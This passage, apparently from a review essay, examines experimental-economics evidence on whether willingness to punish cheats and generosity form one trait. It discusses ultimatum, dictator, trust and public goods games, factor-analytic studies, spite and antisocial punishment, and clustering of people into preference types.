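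The theory is attractive because it explains how strangers can cooperate when self-interest gives them no reason to. A selfish person contributes to a group fund only under threat of punishment, but punishing others costs money, so selfish people won't punish. If enough people will punish at their own expense, even selfish people have a reason to contribute.

If punishing cheats is part of being cooperative, people who punish should also tend to cooperate. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (2019), a review, notes that many models assume punishers also cooperate, though cooperators need not punish. Even this one-way link would produce a sizeable correlation. If 60% of people cooperate, 30% punish, and every punisher cooperates, the correlation between the two yes-or-no choices is 0.53.

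The usual explanation for why punishing and cooperating would go together is a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the inequality model that Blanco and colleagues tested, α measures how much a person minds each point they are behind, and β measures how much they mind each point they are ahead. Accepting 20 points out of 100 would leave someone 60 points behind, so they refuse if 60α is greater than 20, that is, if α is greater than 1/3. A dictator who gives away one point narrows the gap by two, so they give if 2β is greater than 1, that is, if β is greater than 1/2.

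This arithmetic does not require α and β to be related. Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed the model, linked them by assuming that nobody minds being ahead more than they mind being behind. Anyone with a β above 1/2 then also has an α above 1/2, so everybody who gives as a dictator would also refuse 20 points. The model's link between kindness and punishment therefore depends on this assumption, which only data on individuals can test.

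### People who refuse unfair offers

Much of the early evidence for strong reciprocity came from people who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2012) tests whether these people are also kinder than others. In a series of experiments, participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Those who refused unfair offers were no more prosocial in the other games than those who accepted them. They were also no more likely to repay trust, although a link should be easiest to find there because repaying trust is the closest behavior in these games to positive reciprocity.

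Yamagishi and colleagues think people refuse unequal splits to avoid an inferior status. Accepting 20 points while the other player keeps 80 means, in a sense, agreeing to be the lesser party. If people refuse in order to defend their own standing, we have no reason to expect them to be generous. Answers to questions after the games fitted this account, and people who described themselves as assertive refused more often.

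*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger, whom this research group calls "extraordinary altruists". They also turned down unfair offers no more often than a comparison group did. Scores on an altruism questionnaire did predict refusals, although the two groups had similar scores. Seeing oneself as altruistic may be more closely related to indignation at unfair treatment than to donating a kidney.

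Communities can also follow a norm of fair division without being willing to pay to enforce it, at least in economic games. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with American undergraduates. The villagers made roughly equal offers but were much less willing to punish than the students, and most of them would have accepted an offer of zero. This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the fairer villagers were the less punitive ones.

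### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Results are less clear when the punisher is not the victim. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, tested 453 non-student adults from the suburbs of Tokyo. The researchers combined participants' choices in prisoner's dilemmas, group dilemmas, dictator games and a trust game into a single score for prosocial behaviour, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about one.

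The participants also had two ways to punish. In the ultimatum game, they said which divisions of 1,500 yen they would refuse. In the third-party game, they saw how a dictator had split 1,500 yen with someone else, and could pay to reduce the dictator's earnings by four times what they spent. Yamagishi and colleagues counted a division as unfair if the weaker player got 500 yen or less. The table gives the average prosocial score for each combination of choices. The score for people who did neither can be calculated from the other averages.

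| | Refused no unfair offers | Refused at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid nothing to punish unfair dictators | −0.29 (129 people) | −0.33 (119 people) |
| Paid something | 0.53 (61 people) | 0.35 (144 people) |

Prosociality differs far more between the two rows (third-party punishers and non-punishers) than between the two columns (people who refused unfair offers and people who didn't). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen third-party punisher is more prosocial than a randomly chosen non-punisher about 70% of the time, while a randomly chosen person who refused unfair offers is more prosocial than one who didn't about 52% of the time. Within each row, those who refused were if anything slightly less prosocial. They scored very slightly higher overall (0.04 against −0.03) only because they were also more likely to be third-party punishers.

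Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that two kinds of people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. "Altruistic punishers" also punish on behalf of others, while "spiteful punishers" reject offers only when they are the victim. Altruistic punishers are well above average in prosocial behaviour and spiteful punishers are well below, so studies that group them together find no link between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour.

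The cancelling out is real, but these averages don't justify the word "spiteful". The supposedly spiteful people, who refused unfair offers but never paid to punish an unfair dictator for a stranger, were about as selfish (−0.33) as people who did neither (−0.29). They also said they would be more satisfied than the altruistic punishers with exploiting a cooperative partner in a prisoner's dilemma, which is some separate evidence about their motives. But that motive could be greed, which the people who did neither may well share.

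In the study's brain scans, the left caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was larger in the "spiteful" group than in people who punished in both games. Yamagishi and colleagues infer that spiteful punishers enjoy seeing the other person suffer. The scans are weak support for this because the *p*-values were between 0.035 and 0.044 in a search across many brain regions. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that a larger caudate responds more strongly when people punish.

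### Twelve measures and two factors

The Tokyo result is also inconsistent with research that uses a broader set of games. In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017) had 198 people in Germany make 15 kinds of decision, and kept 12 for the final analysis. Eight were cooperative: sending money in a trust game, returning it, giving to charity, giving in a dictator game, making ultimatum offers, contributing to a group fund, holding back from a shared resource, and helping another player through a virtual maze. The other four were second-party punishment, third-party punishment, refusing ultimatum offers, and refusing offers in an "impunity game", where a refusal costs the proposer nothing.

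Two factors explained 33% of the variance. All eight cooperative decisions loaded on one factor at 0.42 to 0.60, and no more than 0.14 in either direction on the other. The four punishing decisions loaded on the second factor at 0.44 to 0.84, and on the cooperation factor at no more than 0.09. When Chierchia and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate, the correlation was below 0.04.

Multiplying the loadings gives the correlations between games that this model implies. They average about 0.26 among the cooperative decisions and 0.42 among the punishing ones. The implied correlation between giving as a dictator and second-party punishment is 0.00. Third-party punishment is also nearly unrelated to cooperation in this study, with a loading of 0.09, whereas the Tokyo averages correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 with the prosocial score. Scoring may have contributed to this gap, because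 the Tokyo analysis compared people who paid anything to punish with people who paid nothing, while Chierchia and colleagues used the average amount. This difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The separation is neat partly because of what Chierchia and colleagues left out. Three of six statistical criteria supported a third factor, but the researchers omitted it because it added only about 5% to the variance explained. They dropped the stag hunt because it loaded on neither factor, and they dropped an entry game and a money-burning game because these loaded differently depending on what participants had experienced beforehand. The money-burning game, in which players could pay to reduce other people's earnings, was the closest thing in the battery to a test of spite. Without it, the "punishment factor" describes how people react to bad treatment, and little can be learned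 from it about unprovoked harm.

Chierchia and colleagues mainly wanted to test how participants' experiences before the games affected their play. They tried to put some participants in a caring mood by telling them they would soon spend ten minutes with puppies training to be therapy dogs. Others took a fake personality test, were told they would direct a group project, and expected to decide how much their subordinates earned. A control group prepared to read a text aloud. Everyone played the games while waiting for these activities, which never took place.

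If kindness and punishment came from a single disposition, something that increased one should increase the other. The puppies raised cooperation scores by 0.47, roughly half a standard deviation, compared with the control group. Their estimated effect on punishment scores was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.13, so a rise in punishment similar in size to the rise in cooperation is very unlikely. The result held when Chierchia and colleagues left out people who had worked out the study's purpose.

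The evidence about power is weaker. People who expected to be in charge punished more than those who expected puppies, by 0.36, but not significantly more than the control group. Their cooperation did not differ significantly from either group's. Chierchia and colleagues say punishment comes from a separate motivational system concerned with status, which would fit the 2012 explanation of refusals. This experiment shows only that a caring mood makes people more generous without making them more punitive.

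In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021) used the same 12 measures and again found two factors, which explained 31% of the variance and correlated at −0.1. Because the same research group used the same games, this is better evidence that the structure is repeatable than that it is universal. Two weeks after the games, participants completed a separate task that classified them as prosocial or selfish by how much they valued other people's outcomes. The prosocial participants had cooperated more, by 0.60, but there was no detectable difference in how much the two groups had punished.

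This time the researchers made participants either afraid, by telling them they would face a simulated job interview, or angry, by unfairly criticizing an essay they had just written. Among selfish participants, the frightened ones cooperated about a standard deviation more than the angry ones, and about as much as prosocial participants did. Perhaps frightened people look for allies. Neither emotion significantly affected punishment. The result for anger is surprising because earlier studies had linked anger to more punishment, but the person who provoked the participants wasn't in the games, and people may direct their anger only at whoever caused it.

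### What a correlation of zero rules out

Levine's simple model, with its one fixed weight *a*, predicts that nobody will both refuse an offer of 20 points out of 100 and give as a dictator, which is the opposite of what strong reciprocity predicts. If half of people give and 30% refuse, the correlation between the two choices under the model would be −0.65.

In Levine's richer version, the weight also depends on what the other player seems to be like. A person with a higher *a* still puts more weight on every partner, including cheats, than a person with a lower *a* would, so this version also predicts that more altruistic people will punish less.

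Noisy choices could not easily hide a real link in either direction. In the 2017 data, the average loading was 0.51 for cooperative decisions and 0.65 for punishing ones. If one trait lay behind both, a typical cooperative decision and a typical punishing one would correlate at about 0.33 under strong reciprocity, or about −0.33 under Levine's account. The loadings imply an average correlation of almost exactly zero.

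So people must differ in at least two ways. The simplest way to allow for this is to give each person a second number, *b*, for how strongly they respond to conduct. Their weight on a stranger's payoff is *a*, their weight on the payoff of someone who has cooperated is *a* + *b*, and their weight on a cheat's is *a* − *b*. Under the thresholds from the New Zealand games, they transfer 30 points to a cooperator if *a* + *b* is above 1/2, and give up 1 point to remove 5 from a cheat if *a* − *b* is below −1/5.

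| *a* | *b* | Weight on a cooperator | Weight on a cheat | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Rewards cooperators and punishes cheats |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Rewards cooperators and never punishes |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Punishes cheats but doesn't reward cooperators |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Pays to harm both |

Only the person in the top row is a strong reciprocator in the full sense. The person with an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 0.3 responds to kindness as strongly as to cheating, but punishes without cooperating because punishing costs little in these games and cooperating costs a lot.

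Two numbers per person may still be too few to describe how people play. In this model, dictator giving depends on *a*, repaying kindness on *a* + *b*, and punishing cheats on *b* − *a*. If giving is unrelated to punishing, as most of the data suggest, then the covariance (the unscaled form of correlation) between *a* and *b* − *a* is zero. The covariance between *a* and *b* then equals the variance of *a*, which is possible only if *b* varies at least as much from person to person as *a* does. The covariance between *a* + *b* and *b* − *a* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *a*, so people who repay kindness should punish more unless the two variances are equal.

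The 2014 American study found a weak link between repaying trust and second-party punishment, which hints at this. But the 2012 experiments found no link between repaying trust and refusing unfair offers, and the loadings that Chierchia and colleagues reported in 2017 imply a correlation of about −0.06 between repaying trust and second-party punishment. Returning kindness and returning harm therefore probably need separate scores.

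The Global Preference Survey, which uses questionnaire items to measure social preferences, already measures positive reciprocity, negative reciprocity, trust and altruism separately. The survey's designers chose to separate them, and the items are useful here only if they predict what people do with money. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested this in Tehran by comparing people's answers with their behaviour in the corresponding games. In a large representative survey of Germans, personal characteristics had different effects on the two kinds of reciprocity, which is further evidence that they are distinct.

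### What a punisher may want

A number for "response to bad conduct" still combines several motives. Somebody who refuses an offer of 20 points out of 100 may want equal payoffs, revenge, or better behaviour from the proposer in future. They may also want to protect their standing, or simply enjoy hurting people. Because all these motives lead to the same refusal, Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021), in *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, recommend studying situations in which the motives play different roles. The table shows which of four motives could explain each of five choices.

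| Choice | Equality | Revenge | Protecting one's standing | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 20 points in the ultimatum game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse 20 points in the impunity game | No | No | Yes | No |
| Punish someone who cheated a third person | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Punish the most generous contributor to a fund | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Destroy the money of an equally rich stranger | No | No | No | Yes |

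The impunity game is the most revealing of these because a refusal makes the outcome less equal and takes nothing from the proposer. If the responder accepts 20 points, the proposer has 80 and the gap is 60. If the responder refuses, they get nothing and the proposer still has 80, so the gap grows to 80. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (2009) points out that researchers often observe such refusals, but that the standard explanations, inequality aversion and reciprocity, can't account for them. In experiments that Toshio Yamagishi and co-authors published the same year, about 30% to 40% of people who faced an unfair offer refused it even though this made the outcome more unfair.

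Some people refuse unfair offers even when the proposer will never find out, so they can't be doing it to show the proposer what they think. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) confirmed that refusals were well above zero in private, and found that they were more common when reputation could play a part. Anger or self-respect seems to be enough to make some people refuse, and concern for how they look leads more people to do so.

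Refusals in the impunity game loaded on the punishment factor at 0.44 in 2017 and 0.46 in 2021, alongside choices that do take money from wrongdoers. What these choices have in common must therefore include something that leads people to give up their own money to no effect, which fits resentment but not norm enforcement.

Researchers disagree about how much emotion explains why people refuse unfair offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compares two explanations. People may refuse because they prefer the result, whether that is a fairer outcome or a punished proposer, or because anger overrides their preferences. The paper favors the first explanation. The dispute has limited bearing on whether cooperativeness is one trait, because a taste for punishing and a quick temper can both vary independently of generosity.

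Third-party punishment rules out revenge and personal status as motives, so Yamagishi and colleagues treat it as altruistic. They go too far in saying that spite has no role in it. A person who likes to see others lose money could fine an unfair dictator for that reason. To rule out spite, researchers have to check that the same person doesn't also fine fair dictators.

### Harming people who did nothing wrong

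Some of the New Zealand players paid to punish partners who had cooperated, which researchers call antisocial punishment. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) defines it as punishing the players who contribute most to the group. The study had 118 players in groups of twelve and reshuffled the groups after every round. A free rider who has just been punished may guess that a generous player was responsible and punish that player in return. Reshuffling the groups makes this kind of revenge a less likely explanation for antisocial punishment.

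Antisocial punishment is far more common in some places than in others. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some groups, people punished high contributors as much as low contributors, while in others they punished almost only low contributors. Where antisocial punishment was strong enough, the option to punish did not increase cooperation. A measure that counts all points spent on punishment would therefore treat punishing high contributors and punishing low contributors as the same trait.

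Kimmo Eriksson and co-authors argued in 2014 that "altruistic" and "antisocial" punishers are largely the same people, and that their use of punishment is unrelated to how much they contribute. If they were different people, researchers could separate them by whom they punish. In the two-number model, either these people have an *a* below zero, or the model is wrong about them and punishing is a separate habit.

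The clearest tests of spite are those in which neither player has provoked the other. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh devised one such test, the "joy-of-destruction game", in which two players each receive some money and decide how much of the other's to destroy. When players did not have to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others, undetected and at no cost to themselves. Most people did either no harm or as much as they could, and most were consistent from one trial to the next. Levine's simple model predicts this, because when harm is free, anyone with an *a* even slightly below zero should do the maximum and anyone with an *a* above zero should do none. The model fits spite better than it fits giving, where most people choose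 something in between. But doing the maximum harm is not evidence of strong spite, since even a slight preference for others having less would produce it.

Because harm was free, the experiment can't show who would pay to cause it. It also leaves open whether spiteful people are ungenerous, since testing that requires seeing what the same people do when they can help. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used a design that could narrow this gap. After a chance to earn money, participants chose one action toward an anonymous partner from a full range of social behaviour. Anyone who chose a harmful option had therefore passed up a chance to help, which isn't true of people who can only destroy or do nothing.

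### What defenders of strong reciprocity can reply

One defence of the theory is that the ultimatum game is a poor test of it, because refusing a bad offer protects the person who refuses, while the theory is about enforcing norms that benefit others. On this argument, third-party punishment is the better test, and the Tokyo study found a substantial link between it and prosocial behaviour. But in the American study of 2014, the New Zealand replication and both studies by Chierchia and colleagues, third-party punishment grouped with the other punishing choices rather than with the cooperative ones.

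Defenders can also point to many public goods experiments in which the people who contribute most do most of the punishing. This pattern may be misleading, as Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) explain in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. In most of those experiments, people contribute simultaneously and under threat of punishment, so their contributions reflect their beliefs as well as their dispositions. Someone who would match others' contributions but expects them to contribute nothing will look like a free rider, and a selfish person who fears punishment will look like a cooperator.

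Weber, Weisel and Gächter therefore measured people's willingness to match others' contributions separately, before they played a one-shot public goods game with punishment. According to the 2019 review, free riders punished just as much as cooperators. Gächter himself helped develop the theory that this result challenges.

A version of strong reciprocity may still hold. Punishing in these games usually costs 1 point for every 3 to 5 points removed, while contributing is expensive. The person with an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 0.3 would therefore look like a free rider who punishes, even though they respond equally to good and bad conduct. An experiment could test this by varying the costs of punishing and contributing for the same people. If a single *b* determines both responses, free riders who punish should start to repay kindness once repaying it becomes cheap enough.

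Strong reciprocators exist as a type. In Tokyo, 144 of the 453 participants both refused unfair offers and paid to punish unfair dictators, about 25 more than would be expected if the two choices were unrelated. On average, these participants behaved much more prosocially than the rest. That may be enough for the theory to explain why groups cooperate, since a shared fund survives if enough members contribute and enough punish those who don't, whether or not they are the same people. But anyone who defends the theory this way gives up the claim that rewarding kindness and punishing cheats come from one disposition, and has no reason to add a person's punishments to their gifts when scoring how cooperative they are.

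## How many dimensions appear when more behaviours are measured?

Most studies that found two factors, one for cooperation and one for punishment, measured little else. A factor analysis can find a factor only if at least two of the measures share it. If a study includes just one test of spite, the analysis can't separate what is distinctive about spite from noise, however much people differ in it. Studies that measure a wider range of behaviour have found three, four or six dimensions, and the number depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers included and how they scored them.

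### Fourteen measures and four factors

Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016), in *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, combined 14 measures from economics and psychology. These included dictator giving, trust, and second-party and third-party punishment. Participants also donated to charities and divided imaginary money with people they knew well or barely at all. In a maze game, they raced to a treasure and could use their keys to open the way for another player. Three questionnaires measured helpfulness, empathy and cynical self-interest.

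The researchers looked for factors in a sample of 187 adults, then tested the result on another 142. They found four factors, which together explained 49% of the variance.

| Factor | Share of variance | Main measures, with the size of their loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 15% | Helping in the maze (0.67), generous allocations (0.66), generosity to distant acquaintances (0.60), dictator giving (0.60), trust (0.42), donations (0.34) |
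| Norm-motivated | 13% | Third-party punishment (0.88), second-party punishment (0.86), helping those who helped before (0.20) |
| Strategic | 11% | Giving more under threat of punishment (0.82), letting the cost decide whether to help (0.63) |
| Self-reported | 10% | Helpfulness (0.76), empathy (0.76), low cynicism (0.47) |

People's scores on the four factors were uncorrelated, although the method allowed them to correlate. Women described themselves as more prosocial than men did, but scored lower on the altruistic factor. Taken at face value, these results rule out a general trait.

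Two of the four factors are doubtful, however. One is the norm-motivated factor, which is meant to combine punishing unfairness with returning favours. Its two punishment measures correlated with each other at 0.58 and 0.64 across the two samples, but the tendency to help those who had helped before correlated with them at only 0.02 to 0.08. This factor is therefore the same punishment factor found in the earlier studies, and it provides almost no evidence that people who punish are especially likely to return favours.

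The evidence for the strategic factor is weaker. The two measures that define it correlated at 0.24 in the first sample and at −0.22 in the second. If both measures reflected one trait, the correlation should have the same sign in both samples.

### A factor made by subtraction

The measure of strategic giving was the amount a person gave to someone who could punish them, minus the amount they gave as a dictator. Dictator giving therefore entered the analysis twice, once on its own and once subtracted in the strategic score. Anything that raises a person's dictator gift, including carelessness, lowers their strategic score by the same amount.

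Suppose the two kinds of giving vary equally from person to person and correlate at *r*. The difference between them then correlates with dictator giving at

−√((1 − *r*)/2)

If the two kinds of giving have equal spread, this correlation is −0.71 when they are unrelated and still −0.5 when they correlate at 0.5. It is negative whenever *r*, the correlation between the two kinds of giving, is below 1, so it is very weak evidence about people's motives.

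The actual correlations were −0.51 and −0.44. Together with the published standard deviations, they imply that giving under threat correlated with dictator giving at about 0.29 in the first sample and 0.47 in the second, so people who gave more as dictators also tended to give more when they could be punished. If the analysis had used the amounts themselves, giving under threat would probably have loaded on the altruistic factor. Böckler and colleagues call the dependence artificial, so they assigned dictator giving to the altruistic factor even though it also loaded on the strategic one at −0.58.

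Their trust score was also a difference, the amount a person sent to another player minus the amount they staked on a computer in an otherwise similar gamble. This is a sensible way to separate trust from a taste for risk, but it weakens the link between trust and generosity. Its average correlation with the other five measures on the altruistic factor was 0.15 in the first sample and 0.02 in the second. Subtracting one noisy choice from another also adds noise, so it's hard to know whether trust has little to do with generosity or the score is unreliable.

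### One general factor, without punishment

A commentary in the same journal found a more basic problem in the test on the second sample. In the published solution, a person one standard deviation higher on the strategic factor would be about nine standard deviations higher on strategic giving. Squaring this loading of about 9 implies that the factor explains about 81 times the total variance in strategic giving. That would leave a residual variance of about −80, which is impossible because variance cannot be negative. Second-party punishment also had an impossible, though less extreme, loading. When the commentators reran the four-factor model, it failed to reach a solution.

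They dropped the strategic and norm-motivated factors, along with five measures, and compared several structures for the remaining nine measures. The fit index in the table is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming the measures are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The last column gives a score that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, but they can only be compared within a sample.

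| Structure | Fit index in the two samples | Penalised score in the two samples |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.65 and 0.72 | 9,823 and 7,390 |
| One factor, plus extra links within two pairs of measures | 0.88 and 0.97 | 9,795 and 7,371 |
| General factor, plus one for games and allocations | 0.97 and 1.00 | 9,806 and 7,380 |
| General factor, plus one for questionnaires | 0.90 and 0.99 | 9,800 and 7,377 |
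| Two correlated factors | 0.90 and 1.00 | 9,797 and 7,372 |

One factor was clearly not enough. The commentators prefer the model with a general factor and an extra factor for games and allocations, which has the best fit index in the first sample and ties for the best in the second. But on the penalised score, that model does worse in both samples than every other model except the plain one-factor version. All the models below the first row include at least one link that the commentators added after seeing the data. These samples are too small to settle which structure is right.

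The two factors in the last row, games and questionnaires, correlated at 0.50 in the first sample and 0.51 in the second. Böckler and colleagues reported uncorrelated scores, but most of the difference probably comes from noise, which the factor model corrects for, as it did for the New Zealand stability figure. Before that correction, game and allocation measures in the first sample correlated with questionnaires at only about 0.09 on average, and with one another at about 0.20.

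Böckler and colleagues also tested whether their factors merely reflected the type of test, by fitting a model with one factor each for economic games, computer tasks, questionnaires and imaginary allocations. The model fitted badly, and they concluded that the measures cluster by concept. But it didn't include a trait shared across the types of test. The reanalysis found that a model with both a general trait and a factor specific to games can fit the data, so the games factor could still be due to the type of test.

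The commentary's general factor depends on which measures the commentators left out. They had good statistical reasons to drop the strategic measures, but their case for dropping punishment was partly conceptual. They argued that measures of "prosociality" should correlate positively with one another, and that people may punish to defend their status. That may be right, but a researcher who keeps only the measures that correlate with the rest is very likely to find a general factor. The two punishment measures correlated more strongly with each other than almost any other pair in the study, though they had little relation to generosity. So the commentary supports a general factor in giving, helping and describing oneself as kind, and can't show that punishment belongs to it.

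The commentators say they were not offering a final structure. A later review of this research presents the original three-component framework and leaves out the strategic component.

### Twenty-one behaviours in a representative sample

Both analyses used samples of fewer than 200 people. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Eight of the behaviours were social, and the rest concerned risk and uncertainty, overconfidence, and patience. The survey took 45 minutes to an hour, and participants earned about $9 on average. They made many of the decisions twice, in slightly different forms, so the researchers could estimate what some of the correlations would be without noise.

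The eight social behaviours formed three components. When Chapman and colleagues analysed all 21 behaviours together, they found six components, and the social behaviours were still in three of them.

| Component | Social behaviours | What joined them in the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Dictator giving, sending money in the trust game, returning money after a small or a large transfer | Nothing |
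| Punishment | Fining a player who returned nothing, fining a player who had trusted them with everything | Impatience |
| Inequality aversion | Giving up money to avoid having more than another person, giving up money to avoid having less | Reluctance to pay for a lottery ticket, and two related attitudes to risk |

The other three components covered further attitudes to risk, attitudes to uncertainty, and overconfidence.

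The generosity component explained 34% of the variance in the eight social behaviours, but only 14% in all 21. The percentage fell because more behaviours were included, not because people were less consistent. Each behaviour contributes one unit of variance, so the component explained 2.7 units (34% of eight) in the first case and 2.9 units (14% of 21) in the second, which is about the same amount. Comparing such percentages between studies with different numbers of measures is therefore misleading.

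The number of components also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Chapman and colleagues kept a component if it explained more variance than the corresponding component in randomly generated data, which gave six. Another common rule would have given eight, splitting the generosity component into one for giving and trusting and another for returning money. The same data could therefore be used to argue that reciprocity is its own dimension.

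Still, the correlations are strong. Dictator giving correlated with sending money in the trust game at 0.60, well above the 0.2 or 0.25 typical of other studies. Returning money correlated with giving at 0.34 and with sending at 0.49. Correcting for noise can't explain the 0.60, because the correction requires repeated measurements and the survey measured each of these choices only once. Perhaps the giving and sending questions looked alike to people filling in a long survey.

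Generosity was again nearly unrelated to punishment, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.08. This survey also separated two targets of punishment that most studies combine. About two-thirds of people paid to fine a player who had received everything and returned nothing, and a third paid to fine the player who had sent everything. Nearly all of those who fined the sender also fined the player who returned nothing, and the two fines correlated at 0.43. This counts against "norm-motivated" as a name for the punishment factor, because someone enforcing a fairness norm has no reason to fine the victim.

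The evidence that inequality aversion is a separate component is weaker. Disliking having more than others correlated at only 0.26 with disliking having less, and almost as strongly, at 0.25, with dictator giving. The two measures form a separate component from generosity mainly because people who disliked having less were no more generous than others and were less willing to trust (a correlation of −0.20). When Chapman and colleagues left out the dislike of having more, the eight-behaviour analysis produced only two components, and the dislike of having less became part of the punishment component.

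Even so, the correlation of 0.26 between disliking being ahead and disliking being behind is hard to explain with a single weight on other people's payoffs. In Levine's simple model, a person with a higher weight, *a*, will give up more to avoid being ahead and less to avoid being behind, so the two dislikes should correlate negatively. Chapman and colleagues compared their results with several theories of altruism and inequality aversion, and none matched the whole pattern.

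### Sorting people instead of behaviours

Factor analysis gives each person a score on every dimension. Another approach is to look for groups of people who behave alike. If a population consists of a few distinct types, knowing someone's type may be more informative than knowing how cooperative they are.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018), university students in Zurich made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. The choices differed in how much it cost to raise or lower the other person's payoff, whether the student was ahead or behind, and whether the other person had just treated them kindly or unkindly. The students made all the choices again three months later. The analysis covers 160 students and excludes 14 whose answers were too inconsistent.

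The researchers fitted models with two, three and four types, without deciding in advance what the types would be. The three-type model assigned people to types most clearly. The table gives the most that an average member of each type would pay to raise the other person's payoff by $1. A negative amount is what they would pay to lower it by $1.

| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
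|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | $0.86 | $0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | About zero | −$0.78 |

These amounts are the same as *a* in Levine's simple model, except that each person now has two. Having two explains why people so often share part of their money instead of all or none, which the simple model could not explain. After a kind act, a strong altruist's amounts rise to $1.59 when ahead and $0.45 when behind. Returning 1 point in the New Zealand trust game requires an amount above $1, so a strong altruist with these averages would return points only while ahead. After receiving 150 points, they would return 100, which leaves both players with 100.

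Describing how the three types behave takes two numbers, although one is enough to rank them. Strong altruists are the kindest and behindness-averse people the least kind in both columns. But strong and moderate altruists differ mainly in what they do when ahead, while moderate altruists and behindness-averse people differ mainly in what they do when behind.

No purely selfish type appeared, partly because the experiment offered very cheap ways to help. A person who will give someone a dollar when it costs 15 cents, but not when it costs a dollar, looks selfish in a game that offers only the second choice.

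The types' preferences and membership were stable over the three months, whereas models with two or four types were much less stable. The types also predicted behaviour in other games fairly well. Strong altruists rewarded a fair act more than moderate altruists did, and behindness-averse people punished the most. But behindness-averse people also repaid trust when it was not too expensive, which the model predicts they would never do.

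### Where fairness separates from altruism

A dislike of inequality in both directions is missing from the student types but appears when the sample is broader. In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made 12 decisions, choosing each time among seven ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In some decisions they could pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and in others to lower it. The stranger had done nothing to them and could not affect their earnings, so gratitude and revenge could not influence their choices.

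A computer program that grouped people by their choices, without any theory of what motivates them, found three groups in each of four data sets. The groups differ in whether their members will pay to help someone who is worse off and whether they will pay to bring down someone who is better off.

| | Pays to raise a poorer person's payoff | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays to lower a richer person's payoff | Inequality averse (45% to 54%) | No group |
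| Does not | Altruistic (30% to 42%) | Mainly selfish (10% to 24%) |

Altruistic and inequality-averse people behave alike when the other person has less. Their choices differ only when the other person has more, because closing the gap then means taking money from that person. An ordinary dictator game, where the giver starts with everything, cannot distinguish them. This may be why fairness rarely forms its own factor in studies of standard games, which include too few choices where kindness and equality conflict.

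The empty cell also affects the correlation between helping and harming. If everyone fitted their group perfectly, willingness to help the poorer person and willingness to make the richer one poorer would correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 in these data sets. Among the Zurich students, the correlation would be strongly negative, because those who paid to harm were the ones who would not help. The two behaviours can therefore seem to reflect a shared trait in one population and opposite tendencies in another.

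Age and education may explain the difference. Bruhin and colleagues cite earlier research in which young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality, and a study of 3,500 Germans in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. The tasks also differed. In the 12 decisions that Fehr and colleagues used to form the groups, the equal split was always the middle of the seven options, so a person who always chose the middle would count as inequality averse.

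But inattentive clicking probably doesn't explain the whole group. The researchers used the three types to predict choices in other decisions where no equal split was available, so an inequality-averse person should choose whichever end makes the gap smallest. The predictions were exactly right 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess among seven options. Separate estimates for each person were about as accurate, at 68% to 70%. Individual estimates are noisy with only 12 choices per person, so the similar accuracy does not mean that people within a type are identical.

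The case for three groups instead of two is fairly strong. Going from two groups to three made people's choices much more similar within each group, while going from three to four barely helped. The results with two groups were also unstable. Among 467 people who took part in both 2017 and 2020, the program combined selfish people with inequality-averse people in 2017 and with altruists in 2020. When it made four groups, the extra one contained under 2% of people in three of the data sets. In the fourth, it split the inequality-averse group in two.

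Like stable averages, similar shares of each type in different years are only weak evidence that individuals stayed the same. Fehr and colleagues call the types strikingly stable, but among the 467 people who took part twice, the selfish group grew from 46 to 75, so at least 29 people changed type, and the number could be far higher.

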